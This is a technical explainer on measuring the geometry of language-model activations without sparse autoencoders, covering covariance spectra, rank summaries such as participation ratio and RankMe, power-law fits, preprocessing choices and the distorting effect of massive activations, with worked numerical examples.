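# Measuring the geometry of activation subspaces in neural networks without sparse autoencoders

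## Activations, subspaces and features

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors called activations. Each vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. A trained network's activations spread widely along some directions and barely at all along others, and different kinds of input can produce activations in different parts of the space. Measuring the geometry of activations means quantifying this uneven distribution.

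Most of the tools are ordinary linear algebra and statistics, applied directly to a table of saved activations. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that researchers train on the first network's activations to break them into interpretable parts.

### How a transformer produces activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A stack of blocks then modifies these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, a linear map called the unembedding converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

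A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds to it. If $x_l$ is the vector at some position before layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the layer's computation, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l),$$

with the complication that an attention layer also draws on the vectors at other positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

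Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another, so different layers can store information in different subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents). A single attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of these dimensions, leaving the rest for the layers in between. Dimensions are still scarce, because each MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

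In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A sensible measurement of the stream should therefore give the same result after a rotation. Inside an MLP, however, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate (neuron) separately, which makes these coordinates different from other directions.

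*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes language models that carry several parallel vectors, or streams, at each position. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as input and distributes its output over them. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams of 4,096 dimensions. The four are identical when they enter the first layer. From the next layer on, their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) is between 0.24 and 0.56, so their contents are related but clearly different. Anyone who measures "the activations at layer 20" of such a model has to specify whether that means one stream, all four joined into a vector of 16,384 numbers, or the mixture the layer receives.

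Once we have chosen the place, we run the network on a body of text, save the vector at that place for each token, and stack the vectors as rows of the activation matrix $X$. This matrix has $N$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, one per coordinate. For Pythia-410M, a small open language model with a 1,024-dimensional stream, 100,000 tokens give a 100,000 by 1,024 matrix. Any number computed from $X$ depends on the text as well as on the network and the place.

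### A cloud of points that is nearly flat

The vocabulary for describing such a table is easiest to learn in three dimensions. Take an activation matrix with six rows:

(7, 4, 2), (1, −2, 2), (4, 1, 5), (4, 1, −1), (4.3, 0.7, 2), (3.7, 1.3, 2).

The mean $\mu$ is the average of the rows, here (4, 1, 2). Subtracting it from every row centres the cloud on the origin. The covariance matrix then records how the coordinates vary, singly and in pairs:

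$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3.03 & 2.97 & 0\\ 2.97 & 3.03 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Many programs divide by $N-1$ instead, which makes little difference for large tables. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the three variances are about equal. The off-diagonal entry of 2.97 shows that the first two coordinates rise and fall almost together, so they hardly count as two separate ways of varying.

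Eigenvectors make this precise. An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix stretches without turning, $Cv = \lambda v$, and the stretching factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, equals the variance of the cloud along that direction. This covariance matrix has three:

| Direction (before scaling to length 1) | Eigenvalue | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 6 | 66.2% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 33.1% |
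| (1, −1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.7% |

The eigenvalues add up to 9.06, the same total as the diagonal of $C$, so they divide all of the variance by direction. More than 99% of it lies along two perpendicular directions. The points therefore lie close to a plane, but the plane is tilted, so you can't detect it from any single coordinate. This procedure is called principal component analysis (PCA), and the list of eigenvalues in decreasing order is called the covariance spectrum.

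The first two eigenvectors span a plane that is a subspace, meaning a flat region that passes through the origin and is closed under adding and scaling vectors. The plane passes through the origin only because the points were centred. In the original coordinates it misses the origin by about 2.1 units, so without centring the points would span all three dimensions.

Projection splits a vector into a part inside a subspace and a part perpendicular to it. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the two unit eigenvectors, the projection of a centred vector $x$ onto the plane they span is $UU^\top x$. For example, the vector (2, 1, 1) projects to (1.5, 1.5, 1), leaving a remainder of (0.5, −0.5, 0), which has length 0.71. The same calculation works with 4,096 coordinates instead of three, but a real spectrum seldom has such an obvious gap, so somebody has to decide how many eigenvectors to keep.

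### Features as directions

A subspace describes the geometry of a cloud of points. Interpretability researchers usually also want to know which properties of the input the points encode. They call each such property a feature, for example that the text is in French or that the sentence mentions a dog.

"Feature" has been hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, but that would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second was any property that people understand, but that excludes properties a network has discovered and people have not. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. For measuring geometry, it is enough to define a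 feature loosely as a property of the input that the network represents.

The linear representation hypothesis concerns the form of that representation. It holds that each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in activation space, and that the activation is a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input. Computing $f_i$ from the text may take many nonlinear steps. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, is linear.

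In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs a plane rather than a single direction. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset.

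A linear classifier can perform poorly because it tests for the wrong feature, even when the network encodes a related feature linearly. In a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, linear classifiers trained on the activations told black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, which could be mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code. Accuracy reached 99% when researchers trained the classifiers to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

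### More features than dimensions

The directions that researchers find for seemingly independent features are often not at right angles. If every feature had its own direction at right angles to the rest, a $d$-dimensional space would hold exactly $d$ features, and counting dimensions would come close to counting features. One of the two explanations that Bau (2024) presents in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* comes from Park, Choe and Veitch, who attribute the lack of right angles to the use of the ordinary dot product. They replace it with one that corrects for the covariance of the unembedding vectors, and argue that concepts which can vary independently, such as male/female and English/French, then become perpendicular. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, an objection that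 Lee and colleagues also report.

The other explanation is superposition, where the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

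The drawback is that features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of features 1 and 2 both being active with strength 1, in which case reading off feature 1 by projection gives 1.31. Sparse features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere in this way. More dimensions also help a great deal, because the number of directions that can be perpendicular to one another within a small tolerance grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues were themselves unsure how far the toy results carry over to large trained networks.

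Overlap alone is not enough for superposition, since a network could have overlapping directions that no decoder could tell apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add the condition that a single decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy, and they show with a small example that the choice of decoder matters. The example stores two on/off features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 is wrong only when both are on. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. So a feature can have a direction even if no linear decoder can recover it accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes linear representation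 from linear accessibility.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition. The SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) computes coefficients $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b)$ from an activation $x$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and reconstructs the activation as $\hat{x} = M^\top c$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$, which favours an accurate reconstruction from few active coefficients. Each row of $M$ is then a candidate feature direction.

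The method assumes that few features are active at once and that each has a single direction. The researcher chooses the number of rows in advance, as a multiple of $d$, so the size of the dictionary is not evidence of how many features exist. The single-direction assumption fails for a feature that lies on a circle, which spans two dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions trained on points from one circle. Their directions divide the circle into arcs, so each SAE represents one two-dimensional feature as several one-dimensional ones. This example doesn't settle how well SAEs work on real networks, which is contested.

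### Six questions about a cloud of activations

People who "measure the geometry" of a layer may be asking quite different questions, and a good answer to one often doesn't answer another.

| Question | Kind of measurement |
|---|---|
| How many dimensions do the activations use? | Summaries of the covariance spectrum; estimates of intrinsic dimension if the data curve |
| How much volume do they fill? | Coding rate, the information needed per vector to store the activations to a set precision |
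| Do groups of inputs occupy different subspaces? | Rate reduction, which compares the coding rate of the whole with that of the labelled groups |
| Do two subspaces agree? | Principal angles between them |
| Does the network use a subspace? | Interventions, such as swapping in the part of another input's activation that lies there |
| Which features does it hold? | No geometric summary; SAEs and other decompositions offer candidates, given their assumptions |

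The six-point cloud is enough to distinguish most of these. Doubling every centred coordinate makes the cloud fill more volume, but it still uses the same two dimensions in the same proportions. The first two points lie on one line and the next two on another at right angles to it, which the count of two dimensions for the whole cloud doesn't show. A second cloud could have exactly the same eigenvalues and lie in a different plane, so comparing subspaces takes angles as well as counts.

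The activation matrix alone cannot establish whether the network uses a direction. The third direction in the example carries only 0.7% of the variance, but a later layer with large weights along it could depend on it entirely. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction for single features, between forming a representation and using it. A classifier that reads a feature from the activations establishes that the representation has formed, but only an experiment that changes the activation and observes the output can establish that the network uses it.

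Identifying the features is the hardest of the six, as the pentagon shows. Suppose its five features vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The resulting cloud has variance $2.5\sigma^2$ in every direction of the plane, and its two coordinates are uncorrelated. Two independent features at right angles, each with variance $2.5\sigma^2$, give the same covariance matrix, so no formula that uses only the covariance can distinguish five features from two.

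The clouds themselves differ in shape because sparse features leave most of the points spread along a few directions, and an SAE tries to exploit this. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised method that works by reconstructing the activations, including an SAE, can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

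## Computing the eigenvalue spectrum and reducing it to one number

The covariance spectrum of a layer's activations is a list of $d$ eigenvalues. Researchers have several formulas for reducing this list to a single number that describes how many dimensions the layer uses. On the same activations, the results can differ by a factor of 100.

### From saved activations to a spectrum

Write $X_c$ for the activation matrix $X$ after centring. The covariance matrix is then $C = X_c^\top X_c / N$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$. You can also skip the covariance matrix and compute the singular values $\sigma_k$ of $X_c$, which measure how far the whole table of points extends along each principal direction. The two are related by

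$$\lambda_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{N}.$$

The square in this formula causes much of the confusion described below.

For large tables, using the covariance matrix $C$ is usually more practical. With 100,000 tokens from Pythia-410M, $X$ has about 102 million entries and $C$ about one million, and a program can build up $C$ in batches without holding all of $X$ in memory. However, this method loses precision because squaring the values widens their range, and rounding error can obscure the directions with the least variance. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) studies how these statistics change when further training damages a language model. It accumulates the covariance in 64-bit arithmetic, although the activations are 16-bit.

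Forgetting to subtract the mean can change the answer a lot. Language-model activations tend to have a large mean, which looks like an extra high-variance direction in an uncentred matrix. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the spread of embeddings with some of the formulas below, reports that the mean direction dominates the spectrum if it is left in.

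Before summarising the spectrum, it helps to plot each eigenvalue's share of the variance, $p_k = \lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$, against its position $k$, with both axes logarithmic. Eigenvalues often span several orders of magnitude, so on linear axes all but the first few look like zero. A spectrum that falls as a power of $k$ appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. A first point far above the rest means one direction dominates, and a sudden drop means the directions beyond it have practically no variance.

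### Counting dimensions

Suppose some centred activations have eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. They sum to 10, so their shares of the total are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. All four are nonzero, so the ordinary rank is 4. On real data the ordinary rank is nearly useless, because noise and rounding error make almost every eigenvalue slightly positive. One remedy is to ignore eigenvalues below some threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold. Most summaries in use instead allow a direction to count partially.

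The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{10}{8} = 1.25.$$

The stable rank depends only on the total variance and the largest eigenvalue. If one direction holds 80% of the variance, the other 20% could lie in one direction or in a thousand without changing the result. Its main advantage is speed. According to the blog kexue.fm, most of the computation goes into finding the largest singular value, because the total is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The stable rank is a good quick check for whether one direction dominates, but it isn't much use for other purposes.

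The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{100}{65.5} = 1.53.$$

The participation ratio equals $n$ when $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. If one of the $n$ shrinks, the ratio falls gradually from $n$ towards $n-1$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank. Squaring gives the large eigenvalues most of the weight. In the example, the 8 contributes 64 of the 65.5 in the denominator. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) calls the ratio the "hard rank", because one large eigenvalue can keep it low however many small ones there are. It can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because the numerator is the square of the sum of $C$'s diagonal entries and the denominator is the sum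 of the squares of all its entries. It is a sensible default for estimating how many directions dominate.

The covariance effective rank uses entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) = e^{0.708} = 2.03.$$

The exponential turns the entropy back into a count, so $n$ equal eigenvalues again give $n$. Small eigenvalues affect the effective rank much more than they affect the participation ratio. The two shares of 0.05 contribute 42% of the entropy, but less than 1% of the denominator of the participation ratio. The two measures can differ greatly when many directions each have a little variance. In a small LLaMA-style language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP, Jha and Reagen measured a median participation ratio of 25 across the layers and a median effective rank of 582. The effective rank is the better choice if low-variance directions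 are of interest. Reporting both is better still, since the gap between them indicates how much of the variance lies in the tail.

The 95%-energy rank is the smallest number of principal directions that together hold 95% of the variance:

$$k_{95} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i \ge 0.95\sum_i\lambda_i\Big\}.$$

The running totals in the example are 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, so $k_{95} = 3$. This is the number to use when projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions, because it is the number of dimensions to keep. The choice of 95% is arbitrary, however, and a threshold of 90% gives 2 while 99% gives 4. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) avoids depending on one threshold by reporting the rank at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%. Because $k_{95}$ is an integer, a small change in the eigenvalues can also make it jump. In the example, the third direction reaches the threshold exactly, so a rounding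 error could turn the 3 into a 4.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, wanted to judge image encoders without labelled data. Their measure is also the exponential of an entropy, but it uses the singular values of the uncentred activation matrix:

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

with a tiny constant added to each $q_k$ for numerical stability. The example data already have a mean of zero, so the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues: 2.83, 1, 0.71 and 0.71. RankMe is then 3.29. Taking square roots lifts the small values, so a direction with 5% of the variance has 13% of the total here. Garrido and colleagues recommend it only for comparing different runs of the same training method, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance. That warning often gets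 lost when people apply RankMe to language models.

Here are the same summaries for the example and two other spectra. One adds 100 directions to the example, each with variance 0.001, which together hold 1% of the total variance. The other has 1,024 eigenvalues that fall exactly as $1/k$.

| Summary | 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | With 100 faint directions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 1.26 | 7.5 |
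| Participation ratio | 1.53 | 1.56 | 34 |
| Covariance effective rank | 2.03 | 2.23 | 182 |
| 95%-energy rank | 3 | 4 | 704 |
| RankMe (centred data) | 3.29 | 23.0 | 805 |

The faint directions barely change the participation ratio, but they make RankMe seven times as large. This is a serious fault in RankMe if those directions are noise, but they may not be. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten highest-variance directions of Pythia-1B's representations, and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 85%. A summary that depends mostly on the top few directions would therefore describe the part of the space that mattered least for this task.

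For centred data, stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ RankMe, and all four are equal only when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. The 95%-energy rank has no fixed place in this order. For 100 equal eigenvalues, it is 95 while the others are 100. Rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change any of these summaries.

The $1/k$ column is fairly close to what a real model produces. In the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 1,024-dimensional activations, Wang found that the largest eigenvalue accounts for 13.4% of the variance, which makes the stable rank about 7.5. The covariance effective rank is 193, and RankMe is 823 with centring or 771 without. One person could therefore correctly calculate that this layer uses 7 dimensions and another that it uses 800, so a layer's reported dimension is meaningful only if the formula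 is given.

### One name for several formulas

The names of these measures are confusing. The worst case is RankMe and the covariance effective rank, whose formulas look almost identical but, as Wang points out, differ in two ways. RankMe uses singular values, whereas the effective rank uses eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values when the data are centred. RankMe also does not subtract the mean.

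The squaring accounts for the difference between 3.29 and 2.03 in the example. It also explains why a few huge activation values can push the effective rank of a healthy model almost to 1 while its RankMe can still vary.

Shifting the example cloud by 5 units along its fourth principal direction changes its mean but not its covariance. The effective rank therefore stays at 2.03, but RankMe drops to 3.08. In practice, the mean can reverse a conclusion. When Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B with far too high a learning rate, RankMe fell in all three runs, but its centred version rose in two.

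Li and colleagues call their measure RankMe and cite the RankMe paper for it, but their equation uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so this report calls it the covariance effective rank. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) also use the name RankMe for this measure in *Spectral Lens*. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead compute the entropy from the singular values of the activation matrix and call the result the effective rank.

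The confusion goes back to *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007), which defines the effective rank of any matrix as the exponential of the entropy of its singular values. This definition gives 3.29 for the centred activation matrix and 2.03 for the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. Both are legitimate uses of the formula, so "effective rank (Roy and Vetterli)" in a paper could refer to either number.

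The value of "stable rank" also depends on which matrix is used. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the centred activation matrix, this equals the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 1.25 in the example. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies it to the covariance matrix instead, which squares the eigenvalues and gives 65.5/64 = 1.02.

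Other papers use the name "effective rank" for different formulas. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* it means the participation ratio, and in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) it means the 95%-energy rank. The example's "effective rank" could therefore be 1.53, 2.03, 3 or 3.29, depending on the definition. Jha and Reagen also define an "effective dimension", which combines the participation ratio and the effective rank through a harmonic mean and equals 1.70 for the example. Comparing numbers from two papers requires checking the equation, the input matrix, and whether the mean was subtracted.

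### Fitting a power law

The spectral exponent describes how steeply the spectrum falls. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\ln \lambda_k = \text{constant} - \alpha \ln k,$$

so $\alpha$ is the slope of the line on the log-log plot with its sign reversed. The usual estimate comes from an ordinary least-squares fit, as in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026). An exponent of 0 means that all directions have equal variance, and a larger exponent means that the first few hold more of it. Because it describes a shape, it is convenient for comparing layers of different widths, where a count would rise simply because there are more dimensions to count.

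Exponents near 1 have attracted special interest. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, the variance of the $k$-th principal component falls roughly as $1/k$. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) fitted the exponent in image-recognition networks and found that networks closer to 1 tended to perform better on new tasks. Some theory also points to exponents near 1. With infinitely many dimensions, the variances $1/k$ add up to infinity, so a representation with finite variance needs a steeper fall. But in one kind of linear regression with more dimensions than data points, good predictions require an exponent of exactly 1, with a small logarithmic correction. Real networks have finitely many dimensions, where the sum is finite for any exponent, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments do not carry over directly.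 For a language model, an exponent of 1 is therefore best treated as a description of the spectrum rather than a guarantee of quality.

The exponent's implications for concentration are easier to establish. Jha and Reagen generated perfect power-law spectra with 768, 2,048 and 3,072 eigenvalues and added up the variance. The ranges below cover all three sizes.

| Exponent | Largest eigenvalue | First 10% of directions | First 25% | First 50% |
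|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5–7% | 52–55% | 68–71% | 83–84% |
| 1.0 | 12–14% | 68–73% | 81–84% | 90–92% |
| 1.2 | 22–23% | 82–87% | 90–93% | 95–97% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 94–97% | 97–99% | 99% |

At an exponent of 1, about a quarter of the directions hold 80% of the variance, and at 1.2 fewer than a tenth do. By their own figures, half the directions hold more than 80% even at 0.8, which contradicts the claim in their table caption that below 1.2 it takes at least half the spectrum to explain 80%. They report exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the MLP activations of typical LLaMA models, a range in which small differences in the exponent considerably change the share of directions needed.

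Layer width also affects the number and proportion of directions that hold most of the variance, even when the exponent is the same. At an exponent of exactly 1, reaching 80% of the variance takes 181 of 768 directions (24%) in one layer and 549 of 3,072 (18%) in a wider one.

All of this assumes that the power law holds from the first eigenvalue to the last. Real spectra bend, so the exponent depends on the fitting window, the range of positions included in the fit. The four-eigenvalue example is too short for a serious fit, but it shows the problem. Fitting all four points gives an exponent of 2.10, fitting only the first two gives 3, and dropping the first gives 1.05, which a reader could mistake for the well-known value of 1. Fitting every eigenvalue also gives a lot of weight to the smallest and least reliable ones, because with 1,024 eigenvalues, half of the points lie in the last tenth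 of the logarithmic axis.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by fixing the windows in advance. They fit positions 100 to 200 in 12-layer language models, 200 to 400 in 36-layer models and 400 to 800 in 48-layer models. They want to measure the tail, meaning the directions that the model has not yet used much, and they argue that larger models learn more features, so their tails begin later. This is reasonable, though they concede that they chose the windows by an empirical rule and can't find the start of the tail automatically. Their exponents also can't be looked up in the table above, because an exponent fitted to positions 100 to 200 doesn't measure how much variance the first 99 directions hold.

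Some spectra can't be usefully summarized by an exponent. When training goes wrong and an image encoder's embeddings collapse into a few dimensions, the eigenvalues drop abruptly instead of following a line. Garrido and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer RankMe, which assumes no particular shape. Least squares will return a slope even for these spectra, so a reported exponent should come with its fitting window and, ideally, the plot.

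## Preparing the activations and correcting for sample size

A spectrum depends on which texts are run, which layer and tokens are saved, and whether the vectors are centred and rescaled. In one unmodified language model, rescaling alone changes the covariance effective rank of a middle layer from 1 to 309. A small sample of inputs also makes the activations look lower-dimensional than they are.

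### Texts, layer and tokens

Varied text usually spreads activations over more directions than narrow text, and mixing different kinds of text adds further directions. For example, pooling nine languages can give a cloud with nine centres, and the differences between the centres can add as many as eight directions that no single language has. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring the language model Llama 3 on nine languages by computing a participation ratio for each language and averaging the results. For a sample with the wrong mix of categories, they suggest weighting each input by the inverse of its category's frequency.

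Anyone comparing two versions of a model should run both on identical text. Wang used the same 256 sequences for every measurement, so any change in the numbers came from the model.

Some researchers compute a spectrum for each prompt instead of pooling many texts. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, does this for multiple-choice prompts, using the covariance between a prompt's token positions. After centring, a prompt of $T$ tokens has at most $T-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so a long prompt can seem higher-dimensional than a short one merely because it has more tokens. Eliasof avoids this by comparing layers at a fixed sequence length.

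In the Hugging Face software, the last entry in Qwen3's list of hidden states is taken after the model's final normalisation, while the earlier entries are the raw residual stream. A plot of all layers therefore mixes two kinds of vector, and a jump at the end may come from the normalisation rather than the last layer.

Saving the activations at every token gives a large matrix, with about 31,000 rows for Wang's 256 sequences. Chun and colleagues saved only the last token of each text, which gave them 483 rows for each language. This is reasonable for studying how a model represents whole sentences, since the last token can draw on everything before it, but having so few rows introduces a serious bias. The last-token matrix also leaves out the first token of each text, whose vector in many models is hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others.

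### Centring and normalising

Centring removes a large part of language-model activations. In a Qwen3-0.6B model that Wang fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the average cosine similarity between two token vectors in the last layer was 0.39. If the vectors are scaled to the same length, their mean accounts for 39% of their total squared length.

"Centring" usually means subtracting each coordinate's average over the inputs, but it can also mean subtracting each vector's average over its own coordinates. Chun and colleagues show that the two operations generally give different participation ratios. LayerNorm, a normalisation step inside many transformers, performs the second operation, so it does not replace the first.

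Per-token normalisation divides each vector either by its length, which gives it length 1, or by its root mean square, which gives it length $\sqrt{d}$. The two versions differ by a constant factor and give identical summaries. Wang normalises before centring, which gives a different matrix from centring first.

Wang measured the effect on the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024-dimensional activations:

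| Layer | Vectors | Largest eigenvalue's share | Covariance effective rank | RankMe | RankMe, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Raw | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 | 121 |
| 14 | Normalised | 5.8% | 309 | 718 | 782 |
| Last | Raw | 13.4% | 193 | 771 | 823 |
| Last | Normalised | 13.1% | 192 | 765 | 818 |

In the raw vectors at layer 14, a single direction accounts for almost all of the variance. The stable rank is 1.005, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1.01, and the 95%-energy rank is 1. The model is working normally, but its covariance effective rank of 1.06 is so close to the minimum of 1 that it would be useless for detecting a real collapse.

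RankMe stays at 120 because it uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. If the dominant direction had 99.5% of the variance and the rest were spread evenly over the remaining 1,023 directions, the dominant direction would account for only 31% of the sum of the singular values.

Normalisation can change which layer appears higher-dimensional. On raw vectors, the covariance effective rank of the last layer is about 180 times that of layer 14, but on normalised vectors, layer 14's is 1.6 times that of the last layer. RankMe is higher for the last layer in both cases. A claim such as "the middle layers are more compressed" therefore needs to specify both the preprocessing and the formula.

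### Massive activations

The extreme result at layer 14 is caused by massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest in a few coordinates at a few token positions. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that a hidden representation typically has fewer than ten of them, a few orders of magnitude above the other values, and that they usually appear early in the network, stay roughly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few.

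*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early MLP blocks. These blocks multiply two functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. When a token's vector lines up with a trigger direction, the block writes an enormous vector into the residual stream. That vector persists because later layers only add to the stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes the effect to the weights of one layer, but the number of layers seems to vary. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage.

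Massive activations help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that a head attends to when it has nothing to retrieve. The head still has to attend to something because its attention weights must add up to 1. Many heads use the first token as their sink, and it contributes almost nothing to their output.

One long vector is enough to dominate a spectrum. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the uncentred matrix satisfies

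$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. The total of the squared singular values is $M+R$, so the top direction's share is at least $M/(M+R)$ even with no alignment at all. Take a text of 256 tokens in which 255 vectors have length 1. If the first has length 10, its direction holds at least 28% of the total. At length 100 the figure is 97.5%, and at length 1,000 it is 99.97%. Centring does not help much, because one token in 256 hardly moves the mean.

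Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits in the middle layers, where it normally falls to 0.02. This is good evidence that the first token causes the low entropy, so we can learn very little about how the other tokens are arranged from a tiny effective rank computed over all tokens.

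The problem is common. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the top direction's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. It was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and 93–96% in three Pythia models. Even the lowest share, 70% in Gemma-2-9B, limits the participation ratio to about 2.

Such a direction also inflates "variance explained", a common score for approximations of the activations. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the top direction unexplained. The 95%-energy rank has the same weakness, since one direction can reach 95% even if it captures nothing about most tokens.

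Dropping the first token of each text is the simplest remedy, but its effectiveness depends on the model. It reduced the top direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Chun and colleagues, who used only the last token of each sentence, found that the participation ratio of Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers, whereas it falls sharply there when measured over all tokens. Excluding the first token probably explains much of the difference.

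Delisle and Tan instead subtract each vector's component along the top direction. For a covariance spectrum, this amounts to deleting the first eigenvalue. The method works whatever positions the massive tokens occupy, but in a layer without massive activations it would remove an ordinary direction that may carry information.

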